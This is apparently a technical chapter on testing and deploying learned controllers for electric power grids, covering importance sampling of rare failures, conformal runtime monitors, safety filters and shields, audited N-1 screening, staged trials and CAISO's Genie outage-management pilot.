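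The reactor controller in the earlier example fails only when a plant trips (probability 0.01), a meter reads low (0.05) and a reactor switch sticks (0.02) in the same run. These disturbances are independent, so it fails in 1 run in 100,000. If the events are the three disturbances, estimating this failure rate with an error of 10% takes about 270,000 runs instead of 10 million. If the events are the three pairs of disturbances, it takes only about 5,600.

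Using pairs is faster because it leaves out every run with fewer than two disturbances. If the controller can also fail after a plant trip alone, testing only pairs will miss those failures. Even the version that includes single disturbances leaves out afternoons with no disturbance. The tester has to cover the omitted runs separately, with ordinary testing and its $3/n$ limit.

### Small reported errors and missed failures

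In the freeze example, suppose the controller also fails on one ordinary day in 10,000. The true failure probability then triples to 15 in 100,000. But there is a 95% chance that none of the 500 or so ordinary runs fails, in which case the tester still reports 5 in 100,000 with a standard error of 5.5%. If one ordinary run does fail, its weight of 2 raises the estimate about fortyfold.

The reported error reflects only the variation within the sample, so it can't reveal a kind of failure that the sample lacks. Two common safeguards would not have helped here. One is to check that the weights average 1, which they do in this example. The other is to include runs from ordinary days, which already make up half the sample. The following checks are more informative.

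| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Divide the conditions into groups and calculate the $3/n$ limit for each group with no failures | The limit for one group is far above the overall estimate |
| Estimate the rate of a milder, more common failure with both importance sampling and ordinary testing | The two estimates disagree |
| Calculate $q$ for every failure found by an automated search | $q$ gives one of them a much lower probability than $p$ does |
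| Repeat the whole procedure, including the fitting, from different starting distributions | The results differ by more than their standard errors |
| Find how much of the estimate comes from the run with the largest weight | One run supplies a large share |

The first check would have worked on the freeze example. With no failures in 500 ordinary runs, the upper limit on the failure rate for ordinary days is 0.6%, which is 120 times the reported estimate. An honest report would give both the estimate and the upper limit.

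Known bounds can also reveal a bad sampler. Owen and colleagues tested a rival method that samples random directions from the centre of the distribution. On a two-dimensional problem, it was accurate to almost the last digit the computer could store, so that test alone would not have exposed a fault. On 200 problems with 20 to 500 dimensions, its estimates usually fell below the probability of the most likely single event, which is a lower bound on the correct answer. One estimate was too low by a factor of more than $10^{30}$.

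A reported standard error of zero is also a warning sign. On a model of the European grid with 2,869 buses, the union sampler never drew two broken limits at once in 10,000 samples, so every weight was the same and the standard error was zero. By the $3/n$ rule, two limits could still break together in up to 0.03% of samples. In this case, that would change the estimate by only about 0.015%.

### Errors in the assumed probabilities

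Importance sampling estimates the failure rate under the distribution $p$ that the tester supplies. If the tester assumes severe freezes occur on one day in 10,000 but they actually occur on one in 1,000, the true failure rate in the original example is ten times the estimate. The reported standard error is still 5.5%, and more runs would reduce it without correcting the estimate.

The frequency of rare weather is hard to estimate. If 40 years of records contain two severe freezes, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number in 40 years is about 0.24 to 7.2. If a controller fails in half of all freezes, its daily failure probability could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 25 in 100,000. This range is much wider than the sampling error, even without allowing for a changing climate.

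The assumed shape of a distribution matters even more for very rare events. Suppose the probability of exceeding a single line limit is $3.6\times10^{-23}$ under a normal distribution, like the most likely failure in the Polish case. If the true standard deviation is 10% larger, the probability is about 5,000 times as high. If the average fault in the 118-bus study lasted 0.2 seconds instead of 0.1, faults longer than a second would be almost 150 times as common.

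Testers can check how these assumptions affect the estimate without repeating the simulations. Since the weight is $p(x)/q(x)$, they can recalculate the estimate from the same runs using a different $p$. If freezes occur on one day in 1,000, for example, the freeze weight rises from 0.0002 to 0.002 and the estimate from 5 to 50 in 100,000. Testers can then report the range of estimates across all plausible sets of weather and outage rates, including sets in which several outages share a cause. The method fails if the new $p$ includes conditions that $q$ rarely or never draws, such as a longer freeze than any in the sample.

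Reporting the failure rate during a freeze separately from the frequency of freezes lets a grid operator update the frequency as new weather data arrive. The failure rate during a freeze depends mainly on the controller and the simulator.

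## Checking and overriding actions during operation

A failure rate describes a controller over thousands of days, but while the controller is running, other software has to decide every few minutes whether to allow a particular action.

Suppose the two-line corridor, which is secure only up to 100 MW in total, carries 80 MW, and a learned controller proposes to send another 30 MW of cheap power over it. The proposal goes through these stages:

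1. Check the inputs. The measurements have to be recent and consistent with one another. Equal lines should carry equal flows, so readings of 40 and 52 MW would mean that a meter is wrong.
2. Compare the state of the grid with the training data, to find out whether the controller is in unfamiliar conditions.
3. Simulate the result. With both lines in service, each would carry 55 MW. With one line out, the other would carry 110 MW, so the action fails the N-1 check.
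4. Correct or reject the action. A safety filter would cut the increase to 20 MW, while a simpler shield would block it.
5. If no correction works, or an earlier check has failed, hand over to a conventional controller or an operator.

The later stages rely on the same measurements as the controller. If both meters read 10 MW too low, their readings match and pass the input check. The corridor is actually carrying 100 MW, and the "corrected" action raises the flow to 120 MW.

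### Unfamiliar conditions and predicted violations

A detector for unfamiliar conditions typically estimates how likely the current measurements would be under the training distribution and raises an alarm when that likelihood is low. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, show that low likelihood is a poor guide to danger. They trained a controller to balance a pole on a simulated cart, then changed gravity and the pole's length and mass. For many of these changes, the likelihood dropped sharply but the controller kept the pole up. Lee and Lin, in *Distribution Shift in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, add that abstaining whenever a detector finds a shift leads to inaction, and on a congested grid inaction can be the worst choice. A detector can also miss real danger. For example, if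 an operator lowers a line's limit, flows that now exceed it can look as familiar as before.

Lin and colleagues therefore predict violations directly. Their monitor forecasts the next few states and takes the smallest margin among them. For the corridor, this margin would be 100 MW minus the highest total flow forecast for the next five steps. The monitor then subtracts an allowance for forecasting error and raises an alarm if the result is negative.

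Conformal prediction sets this allowance from past errors. If the forecaster overstated the margin by less than 8 MW in 90% of past cases, the allowance is 8 MW, so a predicted margin of 6 MW raises an alarm. The 90% figure holds only if new conditions resemble the past. A robust version tolerates a bounded amount of shift, but the shift in Lin and colleagues' experiments exceeded that bound every time.

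Adaptive conformal prediction needs no such bound, because it keeps changing the allowance:

$$\delta_{t+1}=\delta_t+\gamma(\delta-e_t)$$

Here $\delta$ is the target miss rate, $\delta_t$ is the rate the monitor currently uses to choose the allowance, and $e_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the allowance and 0 otherwise. Lin and colleagues used $\delta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.005$. Each miss lowers $\delta_t$ by 0.0045, which enlarges the allowance, and each success raises $\delta_t$ by 0.0005. Nine successes offset one miss, so the long-run miss rate approaches 10% however grid conditions change.

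However, the guarantee tightens slowly. After $T$ steps, the average miss rate is within $181/T$ of the target, so guaranteeing a rate within one percentage point takes 18,100 steps, or about nine weeks of five-minute steps. If $\delta_t$ starts at 0.1, the rule can also allow 23 misses in a row before $\delta_t$ falls below zero and the allowance becomes unlimited. Those misses would last nearly two hours, and a storm could easily come and go in that time.

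### The cost of false alarms

Lin and colleagues tested their monitor on two simulated cars under conditions that differed from those in training. Recall is the share of violations that the monitor predicted, and precision is the share of its alarms that preceded a violation.

| Monitor | Five distance-sensor beams missing: recall / precision | Noisy distance sensor: recall / precision | Five other vehicles instead of one: recall / precision |
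|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast with no allowance | 0.48 / 1.00 | 0.79 / 0.97 | 0.82 / 0.71 |
| Adaptive allowance | 0.56 / 0.92 | 0.96 / 0.61 | 0.97 / 0.54 |
| Adaptive allowance, retrained forecaster | 0.94 / 0.76 | 0.98 / 0.79 | 0.98 / 0.59 |

The adaptive allowance caught more violations but raised more false alarms. With five other vehicles, almost half its alarms were false. Retraining the forecaster on its largest errors helped in most respects, but the monitor first has to collect those errors under the new conditions, so retraining would not help on the first day of a new kind of weather. The monitor also received exact positions and speeds, and no grid operator has data that exact.

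False alarms would probably be a bigger problem on a grid, where violations are rarer. Suppose the grid is about to violate a limit in one of every 1,000 five-minute steps. A monitor that catches 98% of these cases but raises an alarm in 2% of safe steps would give almost six false alarms a day and a true one every three or four days, so fewer than 5% of its alarms would be genuine. If each alarm switches the grid to a more expensive fallback, the operator may turn the monitor off.

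### The smallest correction that meets the limits

Most safety filters leave an action alone until a predicted margin falls below a threshold, and then replace or adjust it, according to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026). The adjustment is usually the solution of an optimisation problem. In simplified form, the version that Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026) use in *Power System CBFs* is

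$$\min_{u,\;\xi\ge0}\ \lVert u-u_{\text{prop}}\rVert^2+\kappa\lVert\xi\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_j(u)\le\ell_j+\xi_j,\quad u_{\min}\le u\le u_{\max}$$

where $u_{\text{prop}}$ is the proposed action, $u$ the action that goes to the grid, $g_j(u)$ a predicted quantity such as a line flow, and $\ell_j$ its limit. The slack $\xi_j$ is the amount by which the filter lets the action exceed limit $j$, and $\kappa$ is the penalty for doing so. Without slack, the problem has no solution when no action meets every limit, and the filter would return nothing at all.

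On the corridor, the limit is $80+u\le100+\xi$ and the proposed increase is 30 MW. With $\kappa=9$, the filter returns an increase of 21 MW with 1 MW of slack. With $\kappa=99$, it returns 20.1 MW with 0.1 MW of slack. Both solutions slightly exceed the limit, even though an increase of 20 MW would have met it. A builder can avoid this by first solving the problem without slack, and allowing slack only if that fails.

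As with the QP projection, the smallest correction may not be the cheapest. Suppose a line is overloaded by 10 MW and two generators can relieve it. Each megawatt cut at the first generator takes 1 MW off the line, and each megawatt cut at the second takes off 0.5 MW. The smallest correction, measured by squared distance, cuts the first by 8 MW and the second by 4 MW, whatever each costs to run.

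The correction depends on the accuracy of the grid model. Nguyen and Choi (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Filter for Learning-Based Control in Active Distribution Systems*, allow for errors in the line parameters when they correct the reactive power of solar inverters. They use 50 past differences between the model and the real feeder to calculate a band that should contain the error with at least 90% probability, even if the true distribution differs somewhat from the sample. They then tighten each limit by that band. If the band for the corridor's flow were 4 MW on each side, the filter would hold the total at 96 MW and allow an increase of only 16 MW.

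In Nguyen and Choi's simulations of a 33-bus feeder, a reinforcement learning controller broke limits an average of 1,086 times during training without the filter and 5.3 times with it. The filter took 0.015 seconds per action on that feeder and 0.046 seconds on a 123-bus feeder, which is fast enough for decisions made every few minutes. After training, the controllers had no violations in a ten-day test with or without the filter, so the experiment shows a benefit only during training. Nguyen and Choi also assume that the topology is known and fixed, and the 50 past errors no longer describe the feeder if someone reconfigures it.

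### When no safe action exists

Over a few seconds, a filter has to consider how fast the grid is approaching a limit as well as where it is. Albustami and colleagues use control barrier functions for this. Let $h$ be the remaining margin, for example the distance between the present frequency and its lower limit. In the simplest case, the filter requires

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\gamma h$$

so the margin may shrink more slowly the smaller it gets. If the margin shrinks as fast as this permits, it follows $h_0e^{-\gamma t}$ and never reaches zero.

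Suppose the margin is 0.2 Hz and $\gamma$ is 0.5 per second, so the frequency may fall by at most 0.1 Hz per second. A generator trips and the frequency starts to fall at 0.3 Hz per second. If the strongest permitted commands can offset only 0.15 Hz per second of that, the frequency still falls 0.05 Hz per second faster than the condition allows. Albustami and colleagues prove that comparing what a limit requires with the most the controls can deliver is an exact test of whether any permitted command meets the condition for that limit. The test covers one limit at a time, so two limits can each pass it and still need opposite commands. If the shortfall never exceeds 0.05 Hz per second, the frequency can go at most 0.1 Hz beyond its limit, according to their bound.

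In one of the paper's simulations, a generator trip on a four-generator system left the filter without any command that met the condition. The filter reduced the frequency violation by about 27%, by the paper's own measure, but did not prevent it. On the IEEE 39-bus system, the filter cut the worst voltage violation during a moderate rise in load by a factor of 5.6 but did not eliminate it. During a larger rise, the filter kept the grid running, whereas the grid collapsed without it.

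The theory does not cover a grid that starts outside its limits. Two generator buses on the 39-bus system began below the voltage range, and Albustami and colleagues left them out of the filter's list, although an operator would want help with those two buses first.

### A hierarchical controller with a shield

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) claims that a shield enforces safety regardless of how good the policy is or what it was trained on. The controller has two layers. A learned policy chooses between doing nothing and disconnecting one line. A shield then simulates one step ahead in Grid2Op and vetoes the action if any line would exceed 98% of its capacity. According to the paper's appendix, the controller does nothing whenever an action is vetoed, although the main text describes a search for the nearest safe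 alternative.

Malik trained the policies on a 14-substation grid and tested them on the same grid with a forced line outage. The figures are averages over 20 runs of at most 200 steps. A peak loading of 1 means a line reached its limit.

| Controller, forced outage | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-layer policy | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Single-layer policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
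| Two-layer policy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The shield tripled the survival of the single-layer policy. But the table also contradicts the claim of independence, because the single-layer policy still overloaded a line by 14% on average with a shield, while the two-layer policy stayed well within its limits and hardly needed the shield. Results without outages also contradict it, since a trained policy with a shield survived 188 steps on average and random actions with a shield survived only 102. A poor policy can pass every one-step check and still reach a state from which every available action leads to an overload.

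Malik then ran the trained controllers on other grids without retraining. On one unseen grid, the two-layer controller survived 190 steps on average, with a peak loading of 0.84. The table gives the results for a larger grid with 59 lines.

| Controller, larger unseen grid | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-layer policy | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Shield only | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
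| Two-layer policy without shield | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Two-layer policy with shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

Malik presents this as evidence that the design generalises, but the test was too easy to separate the versions, since all of them completed every run, including the single-layer policy with no shield. At Grid2Op's usual five minutes per step, 200 steps is less than 17 hours, whereas RL2Grid's runs last a month. A longer test with forced outages on the larger grid would have been much more informative.

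### A correct model, a safe action and enough time

A shield works reliably with any policy only if its model is accurate. In Malik's experiments, the same simulator generates both the shield's predictions and the actual results, so the shield faces little model error. Malik acknowledges that real operation would require a fast surrogate or a conservative approximation. If a line's limit is lowered but the shield does not receive the new value, it will keep approving flows above that limit. A steady-state shield would also have missed the loss of 3,800 MW of load from PJM's grid in July 2026.

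A safe action also has to be available, both now and later. Suppose the corridor would carry 130 MW, but a battery at the receiving end supplies 30 MW and keeps it at 100 MW. The battery has 15 MWh left, enough for half an hour. If the shield checks only one five-minute step ahead, six checks in a row pass before the battery is empty, and the only plant that could replace it takes two hours to start. A shield that checked two hours ahead would have ordered the plant to start in time.

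Finally, the filter must find the safe action in time. Albustami and colleagues' filter solved its optimisation in 0.27 milliseconds on the 39-bus system, and preparing the equations took longer. The average total stayed below the simulation's 20-millisecond step in every case, but a filter that is fast on average can still be too slow in the worst case. *FAITH* (2026) saves time by training a neural network to produce the correction directly. Its safety condition then holds only up to the network's learning errors, a weakness the check shares with the controller.

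Checking N-1 security requires a separate power flow for each credible outage. On the IEEE 300-bus system, Manoharan measured about 12 milliseconds for one AC power flow after an outage, or roughly 3 seconds for all 268 credible line outages at one operating point. A shield that compared 100 replacement actions this way would take more than five minutes, by which time the next decision is due.

### Audited Selective Verification, step by step

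Audited Selective Verification, which Manoharan published in July 2026, reduces the number of outages that need a full calculation. It works on any proposed operating point, whether a learned policy or an optimiser produced it:

1. A linear surrogate gives every outage a danger score, based on the worst line overload it predicts.
2. The program draws a random sample of outages, the audit, without using the scores, and runs an AC power flow on each.
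3. It tries score thresholds from the strictest upwards. At each one, it counts the audited outages below the threshold and how many of them overloaded a line, and calculates an upper confidence limit for the violation rate of all outages below the threshold.
4. It accepts thresholds as long as this upper limit stays within the operator's budget, and stops at the first that fails.
5. It runs an AC power flow on every outage above the last accepted threshold and skips the unaudited ones below it.

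The surrogate's quality affects only how many outages the program checks. If its scores are worthless, the audit finds violations among the "safe" outages, no threshold passes, and the program checks every outage. The program also runs the audit at the operating point the controller has just proposed, so the bound remains valid under feedback-induced shift.

The simplest case is an audit that finds no violations. The calculation is then the same as for test runs without a failure, with the budget $\alpha$ in place of the failure probability. For 95% confidence, the number $n$ of audited outages below the threshold has to satisfy

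$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

At a budget of 15%, $n$ is at least 18.4, so the program needs 19 audited outages. At a budget of 1%, it needs 299. If one of the audited outages overloads a line, the 15% budget requires 30. Manoharan's experiments use 90% confidence, which lowers the requirement at the 15% budget from 19 to 15. However, the program also chooses among eight audit sizes after checking the results, and correcting for that choice raises the number to 27.

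The confidence level applies to one operating point. A controller that acts every five minutes has 288 operating points a day, so at 95% confidence for each, about 14 could exceed the budget. Requiring 95% confidence that none of the 288 exceeds a 15% budget raises the minimum audit size from 19 samples to 54.

### Audited and unaudited screens compared

Manoharan compared the method with a fixed threshold calibrated on past data, at the same 15% budget. On the 118-bus and 1,354-bus systems, between 50% and 86% of the outages that the fixed threshold skipped under heavier load caused overloads. A threshold that adapts by the conformal rule did better, but on the larger system at least about 50% of the outages it skipped still caused overloads, because the linear surrogate fails there under stress.

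An adaptive rule also needs feedback on whether its decisions were right. A car's monitor gets this feedback within seconds, because it can detect whether the car has hit a wall. The outages that a screen skips almost never happen, so the audit runs a power flow on some of them to calculate what their effects would have been.

The next table compares other common screens on the 1,354-bus system under stress.

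| Screen | Outages given a full AC power flow | Skipped outages that cause an overload |
|---|---|---|
| Skip every outage with no predicted overload | 1% | 33.5% |
| The same with a 10% safety margin | 1% | 33.6% |
| Check the 47% with the worst scores | 47% | 6.8% |
| Audited Selective Verification | 47% | 1.1% |

Checking the worst-scored 47% also stayed within the budget, but only because Manoharan took the 47% from the audited method. Without an audit, an operator would not know what percentage to check.

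The audited method avoided 29% to 75% of the AC calculations at a budget of 15%, and less at stricter budgets. The table shows the share of outages the method still had to calculate.

| System | Outages per operating point | Budget 15% | Budget 5% | Budget 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118 buses | 173 | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| 300 buses | 268 | 25% | 37% | 100% |
| 1,354 buses | 1,749 | 47% | 53% | 76% |

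The paper gives inconsistent results for the largest system at the 15% budget, with another table showing 23% instead of 47%. In Manoharan's experiment with the economic dispatch rule, the saving fell to about 16%. The violation rate among skipped outages was 4.3%, compared with 16.6% for the fixed threshold.

### What a bound on the rate leaves open

A budget of 15% is very loose for N-1 security, which a single dangerous outage violates. If the program skips 200 outages, as many as 30 could overload a line without exceeding the budget. The limit for the unaudited outages is slightly looser, because the 15% applies to the whole skipped group, including the audited ones. If a fifth of the group is audited, the limit for the rest is 18.75%.

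The actual rates were much lower, between 0.3% and 1.2% at single operating points. But on the 300-bus system, a rate of 0.5% among about 200 unchecked outages means roughly one undetected dangerous outage at each operating point. About 11 of the 268 outages were dangerous, so the method found most of them, but it did not establish N-1 security. Manoharan acknowledges this and recommends the method for triage where rules don't require a check of every credible outage. An operator can also check the outages with the worst consequences every time.

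The bound covers only thermal limits, so an outage that pushes the voltage out of range counts as safe. The bound also excludes outages that split the grid or leave the power flow without a solution. These made up about 5% of line outages on the 300-bus system, where counting them as violations did not take the method over its budget. The AC power flow model must also be accurate, since a wrong line rating would affect both the audit and the full checks. Manoharan has not yet tested the method with a trained controller.

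On the 300-bus system, the method cut the check from about 3 seconds to 0.8 seconds. This saving matters little when there is only one action every five minutes, because an operator has time to run the full check. The method is more useful when a shield has to compare many candidate actions or when the list of contingencies is much longer.

### Handing over to a fallback

When a proposed action fails a check, Manoharan suggests rejecting it or sending it back for a new dispatch. The grid still needs a fallback in the meantime. Keeping the existing dispatch is the simplest option and often a good one on a healthy grid, but after an outage that dispatch may be overloading a line. A conventional OPF can find a new dispatch if its inputs are sound. If a faulty meter caused the handover, an OPF that uses the same meter will repeat the error. In that case, the fallback needs either a separate measurement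 or a rule that is safe without one.

When the fallback takes over, the learned controller may also have left the grid in a state the old rules never produced. Suppose the learned controller has shut down a plant at the receiving end of the corridor because cheap imports made it unnecessary. A line then trips, and the fallback calls for 20 MW from that plant, which needs two hours to start. A stricter shield would accept an action only if the fallback could still secure the grid from the resulting state. In this example, it would have kept the plant running, at a daily cost to the operator.

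The system also needs a rule for switching back to the learned controller. If the fallback lowers the corridor's flow to 95 MW and the alarm clears, the learned controller may immediately raise the flow to 105 MW and set off the alarm again. A builder can prevent this by requiring conditions to stay normal for a set time, such as half an hour, before the learned controller resumes.

Handing over to a person takes longer than handing over to software, because the operator has to notice the alarm, work out what the controller was doing and choose an action. The Iberian blackout left less than a minute for all of that. Decisions that quick need an automatic fallback. An operator is a realistic fallback only when the monitor gives enough warning and false alarms are rare enough that the operator still responds to them.

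## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to deploy

A reviewer has to decide which actions a learned controller may take, on which grid, under which conditions and for how long. For example, the reactor controller on the 400 kV grid may be ready to recommend reactor switching in ordinary weekday conditions long before it is ready to switch reactors by itself in a storm.

### The operating range and the claims

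The operating range is the list of conditions under which the controller may act. For the reactor controller, it might require demand between 40% and 95% of the annual peak, no more than one line out of service, at least twelve conventional power stations providing voltage support, and measurements less than ten seconds old. Software can check all of these continuously. An equally important condition is that no relay trips below 435 kV. Live measurements don't show this, so engineers have to inspect the relays.

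Developers can make a controller look better by narrowing its operating range. If it fails mostly on windy nights with low demand, excluding those nights removes the failures from its record, but the fallback still has to run the grid on those nights. A range that covers 95% of the year leaves 438 hours to the fallback. If the grid leaves the range for two hours at a time, there are 219 handovers to the fallback a year, each of which can go wrong.

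The reviewer then matches each claim about the controller to evidence of the right kind.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage stays within limits in ordinary operation | Fresh, independent runs with AC power flow and realistic relays | Unsolved cases missing from the count; many runs that share a few days of weather |
| Performance holds under a named change | Tests of the frozen controller before and after that change | Retuning on the test cases; a baseline that was already poor |
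| The grid stays N-1 secure | A check of every credible outage, at operating points the controller itself produces | One dangerous outage; operating points taken from the old operator's records |
| Failures are rarer than a stated rate | A weighted estimate, plus an upper limit for each group of conditions with no failures | Plausible storm or outage rates that push the estimate above the target |
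| No input in a stated set breaks a limit | A completed proof for the present topology | An "unknown" result; a new line; an input outside the set |
| The shield stops unsafe actions | Tests with faulty meters and an inaccurate grid model | A meter or model error that misleads both the shield and the controller |
| The fallback can take over | Timed handovers from states the controller creates | A plant that needs two hours to start |
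| The controller saves money | A comparison with the existing method, including the cost of fallbacks | No measurements from before the trial |

When a claim includes a confidence level, that level needs testing too. Audited Selective Verification claims with 90% confidence that no more than 15% of the outages it skips would cause overloads. This claim is about how often the rate exceeds 15%, so one low average would not test it. Manoharan therefore divided the outages at random into groups of about a thousand, repeated this with 40 random seeds, and counted the groups in which the rate exceeded 15%. It did in 5.8% of 1,360 groups on the 118-bus system and in none on the two larger systems, so all three were within the permitted 10%. The groups reuse the same simulated outages, so this result supports the statistical method but is little evidence that the simulation is accurate.

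### Screening a new controller with past simulation errors

Before a new controller has acted on the grid, the reviewer has only a simulator's prediction of what the controller would do. Past differences between the simulator and the real grid show how far to trust that prediction. Conformal prediction, which the runtime monitor used to set its allowance, can turn these differences into a safety interval.

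Suppose the old reactor rule has run for $n=99$ days. For each day, the utility compares the measured peak voltage $y$ with the simulated peak $\hat y$ and records the error $e=y-\hat y$. It then sorts the errors from smallest to largest and calculates an upper limit for a new day:

$$U=\hat y_{\text{new}}+e_{(k)},\qquad k=\lceil(n+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$$

If the new error comes from the same distribution as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the true peak is at or below $U$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For $\delta=0.05$, $k$ is 95. If the 95th error is 4 kV and the simulator predicts a peak of 414 kV, $U$ is 418 kV and the controller passes the 420 kV test for that day.

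The new controller may keep fewer reactors connected, however, and take the grid into states where the simulator is less accurate. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) explains that the calibration runs come from one fixed policy, so changing the policy shifts the distribution they are supposed to represent. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies the robust version of conformal prediction to gaps between a simulator and reality, with a known bound $\varepsilon$ on the shift. If $\varepsilon$ is a total-variation distance, the reviewer can use

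$$k=\lceil(n+1)(1-\delta+\varepsilon)\rceil$$

With $\varepsilon=0.03$, $k$ rises to 98. If the 98th error is 7 kV, the upper limit becomes 421 kV and the controller fails the screen. If the controller's real peak would have been 415 kV, this is a false rejection, and the utility keeps its old rule unnecessarily. At $\varepsilon=0.05$, $k$ is 100 but there are only 99 errors, so the screen rejects every controller.

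The decision then depends on $\varepsilon$, which is hard to know in advance. Manoharan notes that reweighting past data could correct for a shift, but only if someone knows how much more or less likely the new controller makes each condition. Running the controller in the simulator shows which states it would visit, but not how wrong the simulator is in those states.

In a trial without authority, the old rule runs the grid while the new controller only records what it would have done. Such a trial can bound the difference between the two controllers' distributions of daily simulation error. On any day, both controllers would produce the same grid states until their first disagreement, so on days with no disagreement they would also produce the same simulation error. If they disagree on 3% of days, the two distributions differ by at most 0.03, provided that each day's starting state does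 not depend on which controller ran the day before.

A controller worth installing will probably depart from the old rule more often than that. The utility could limit departures to 3% of days, but would then gain only 11 days of new experience a year. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach, using data from a safe existing policy to limit how aggressively an untested one may act.

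Even a valid interval gives only modest assurance. At $\delta=0.05$, the true peak could exceed the upper limit on about 18 days a year. Reducing this to one day in 1,000 requires at least 999 days of past errors, or almost three years of data, even without correcting for distribution shift.

The reviewer should also calibrate the controller and its shield together. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), a paper on cruise control in cars, warns that changing the filter based on the calibration result requires fresh calibration or another bound. It also distinguishes statistical coverage from whether the action finally applied meets the safety condition, including when a fallback acts. On the grid, a correct voltage interval would be little use if the command to connect a reactor never reached the switch.

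### From a silent trial to limited authority

In a silent trial, the controller receives live data and records its proposals while operators run the grid as usual. The trial reveals late measurements, unusable proposals and false alarms, which a simulator may not reproduce. Operators should not see the proposals at first, because they might start following them, and the reviewer would then mistake their agreement for evidence that the controller is right.

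The silent trial cannot show the consequences of the controller's decisions. Suppose the controller would have disconnected two reactors at ten o'clock, but the operator left them in service. Its noon proposal then responds to a grid that its decisions would not have produced. To see those consequences, the tester has to copy the ten o'clock state into a simulator, apply the proposal and run the simulation forward. The trial also can't replace rare-event tests, because even a year without a failure would leave a 95% upper limit of about 0.8% on the daily probability of failure.

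Next, the utility should show the proposals to operators as advice, and later let the controller make some changes by itself. It should limit these changes so that the grid can survive a mistake. Suppose the voltage is at most 412 kV when the controller acts, and disconnecting a reactor raises it by 3 kV. Two wrong disconnections could raise the voltage to 418 kV and a third to 421 kV, so a limit of two would be safe if nothing else raised the voltage. If losing a power plant could add another 4 kV, two wrong disconnections could lead to 422 kV, so the controller should disconnect only one reactor before an operator confirms the next.

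Engineers also need to test handing control back to the fallback on the real grid. They can do this first on a quiet day, then repeat it in the harder states that the learned controller tends to create. They should agree in advance on what will end the trial, such as one voltage above 420 kV or two failed handovers. Operators also need to run the grid without the controller regularly, or they may be out of practice when it fails.

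A successful trial at one site is not enough to approve the controller everywhere. In RAND's adoption game, problems appeared only when many operators had the new capability, so the utility should add sites in stages and test them together at each stage.

Retraining or a change to the grid can invalidate earlier evidence. The reviewer can decide in advance which tests to repeat.

| Change | What to repeat |
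|---|---|
| New policy weights | All tests of the policy, including the search for failures, the calibration and the silent trial |
| New line or substation layout | N-1 checks, proofs, and the comparison of the simulator with the grid |
| New data centre or solar plant | Models of how it disconnects, then the stress tests that depend on them |
| New meter or communication link | Tests of delay, missing data and wrong readings |
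| Retrained neighbouring controller | Tests of the whole group |

This list conflicts with frequent retraining. If a silent trial takes six weeks and the controller learns new weights every week, no set of weights will complete the trial. The utility has to retrain less often, or give new weights less authority until they have passed the tests.

### California's outage-management pilot

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's transmission grid, has publicly described a staged trial of an AI tool called Genie. Genie uses language models to help staff review requests to take lines and power plants out of service. It does not control the grid, but a missed conflict between two outages could leave the grid insecure.

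According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, the supplier, Open Access Technology International, first met more than 200 CAISO staff to trace how they worked. It then adapted the models to CAISO's past outages, procedures and vocabulary, and wrote synthetic test cases. In July 2025, operators were testing four AI agents separately, including one that extracts keywords and one that finds similar past outages. The plan was to test them in parallel, add them to the outage software step by step, and make the pilot available there by December.

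In CAISO's own account, *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan write that Genie's suggestions will remain advisory and that operators will keep the final decision. Every potential AI capability must go through testing, review and executive approval. Genie also refers operators to the source documents it retrieves, so they can check an answer against the original procedure.

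Testing the agents separately makes it easier to find the source of an error, but does not show how well they work together. If each of the four is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all four are right in only 81% of cases.

CAISO planned to measure success first by the time operators spend reviewing outages, and in July 2025 it was still working out how long this took without Genie. Time alone would be a poor basis for approval. Suppose that Genie saves ten minutes on each of 200 requests a day, or about 33 hours, but raises the share of requests with a missed conflict from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. Staff would then miss a conflict every two and a half days instead of every five. To detect such an increase, CAISO could add requests with known conflicts to a test set and compare how many operators find with and without Genie.

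The format of a test can also make such a tool look better than it is. In a benchmark by EPRI, leading language models answered 83% to 86% of multiple-choice questions about electric power correctly, but Utility Dive reports that accuracy on open-ended questions was below 50% in some cases. An outage request is closer to an open-ended question, because it doesn't come with a list of possible conflicts to choose from. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

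A controller also needs a clear benefit to justify even a small added risk, and many AI projects bring little benefit. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026), a guide to help utilities judge their readiness for AI, cites data from several industries in which 95% of organisations reported little or no measurable return. The workbook attributes most failures to a poor fit between business needs and the organisation's capabilities, rather than to technology. These figures are not specific to grids.

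### What authorities ask for

Regulators are still finding out where utilities use AI. In September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission opened an inquiry because the extent of AI in the state's utility operations "remains unclear" (Utility Dive, 2026). Utilities must file a complete inventory of their AI uses and disclose their policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with common AI governance frameworks. The commission's definition of AI includes any machine-based system whose predictions, recommendations or decisions can influence real environments, so it covers forecasting and advisory tools as well as controllers. The inventory will help the commission find learned controllers, but it will also need test results to judge whether they are safe.

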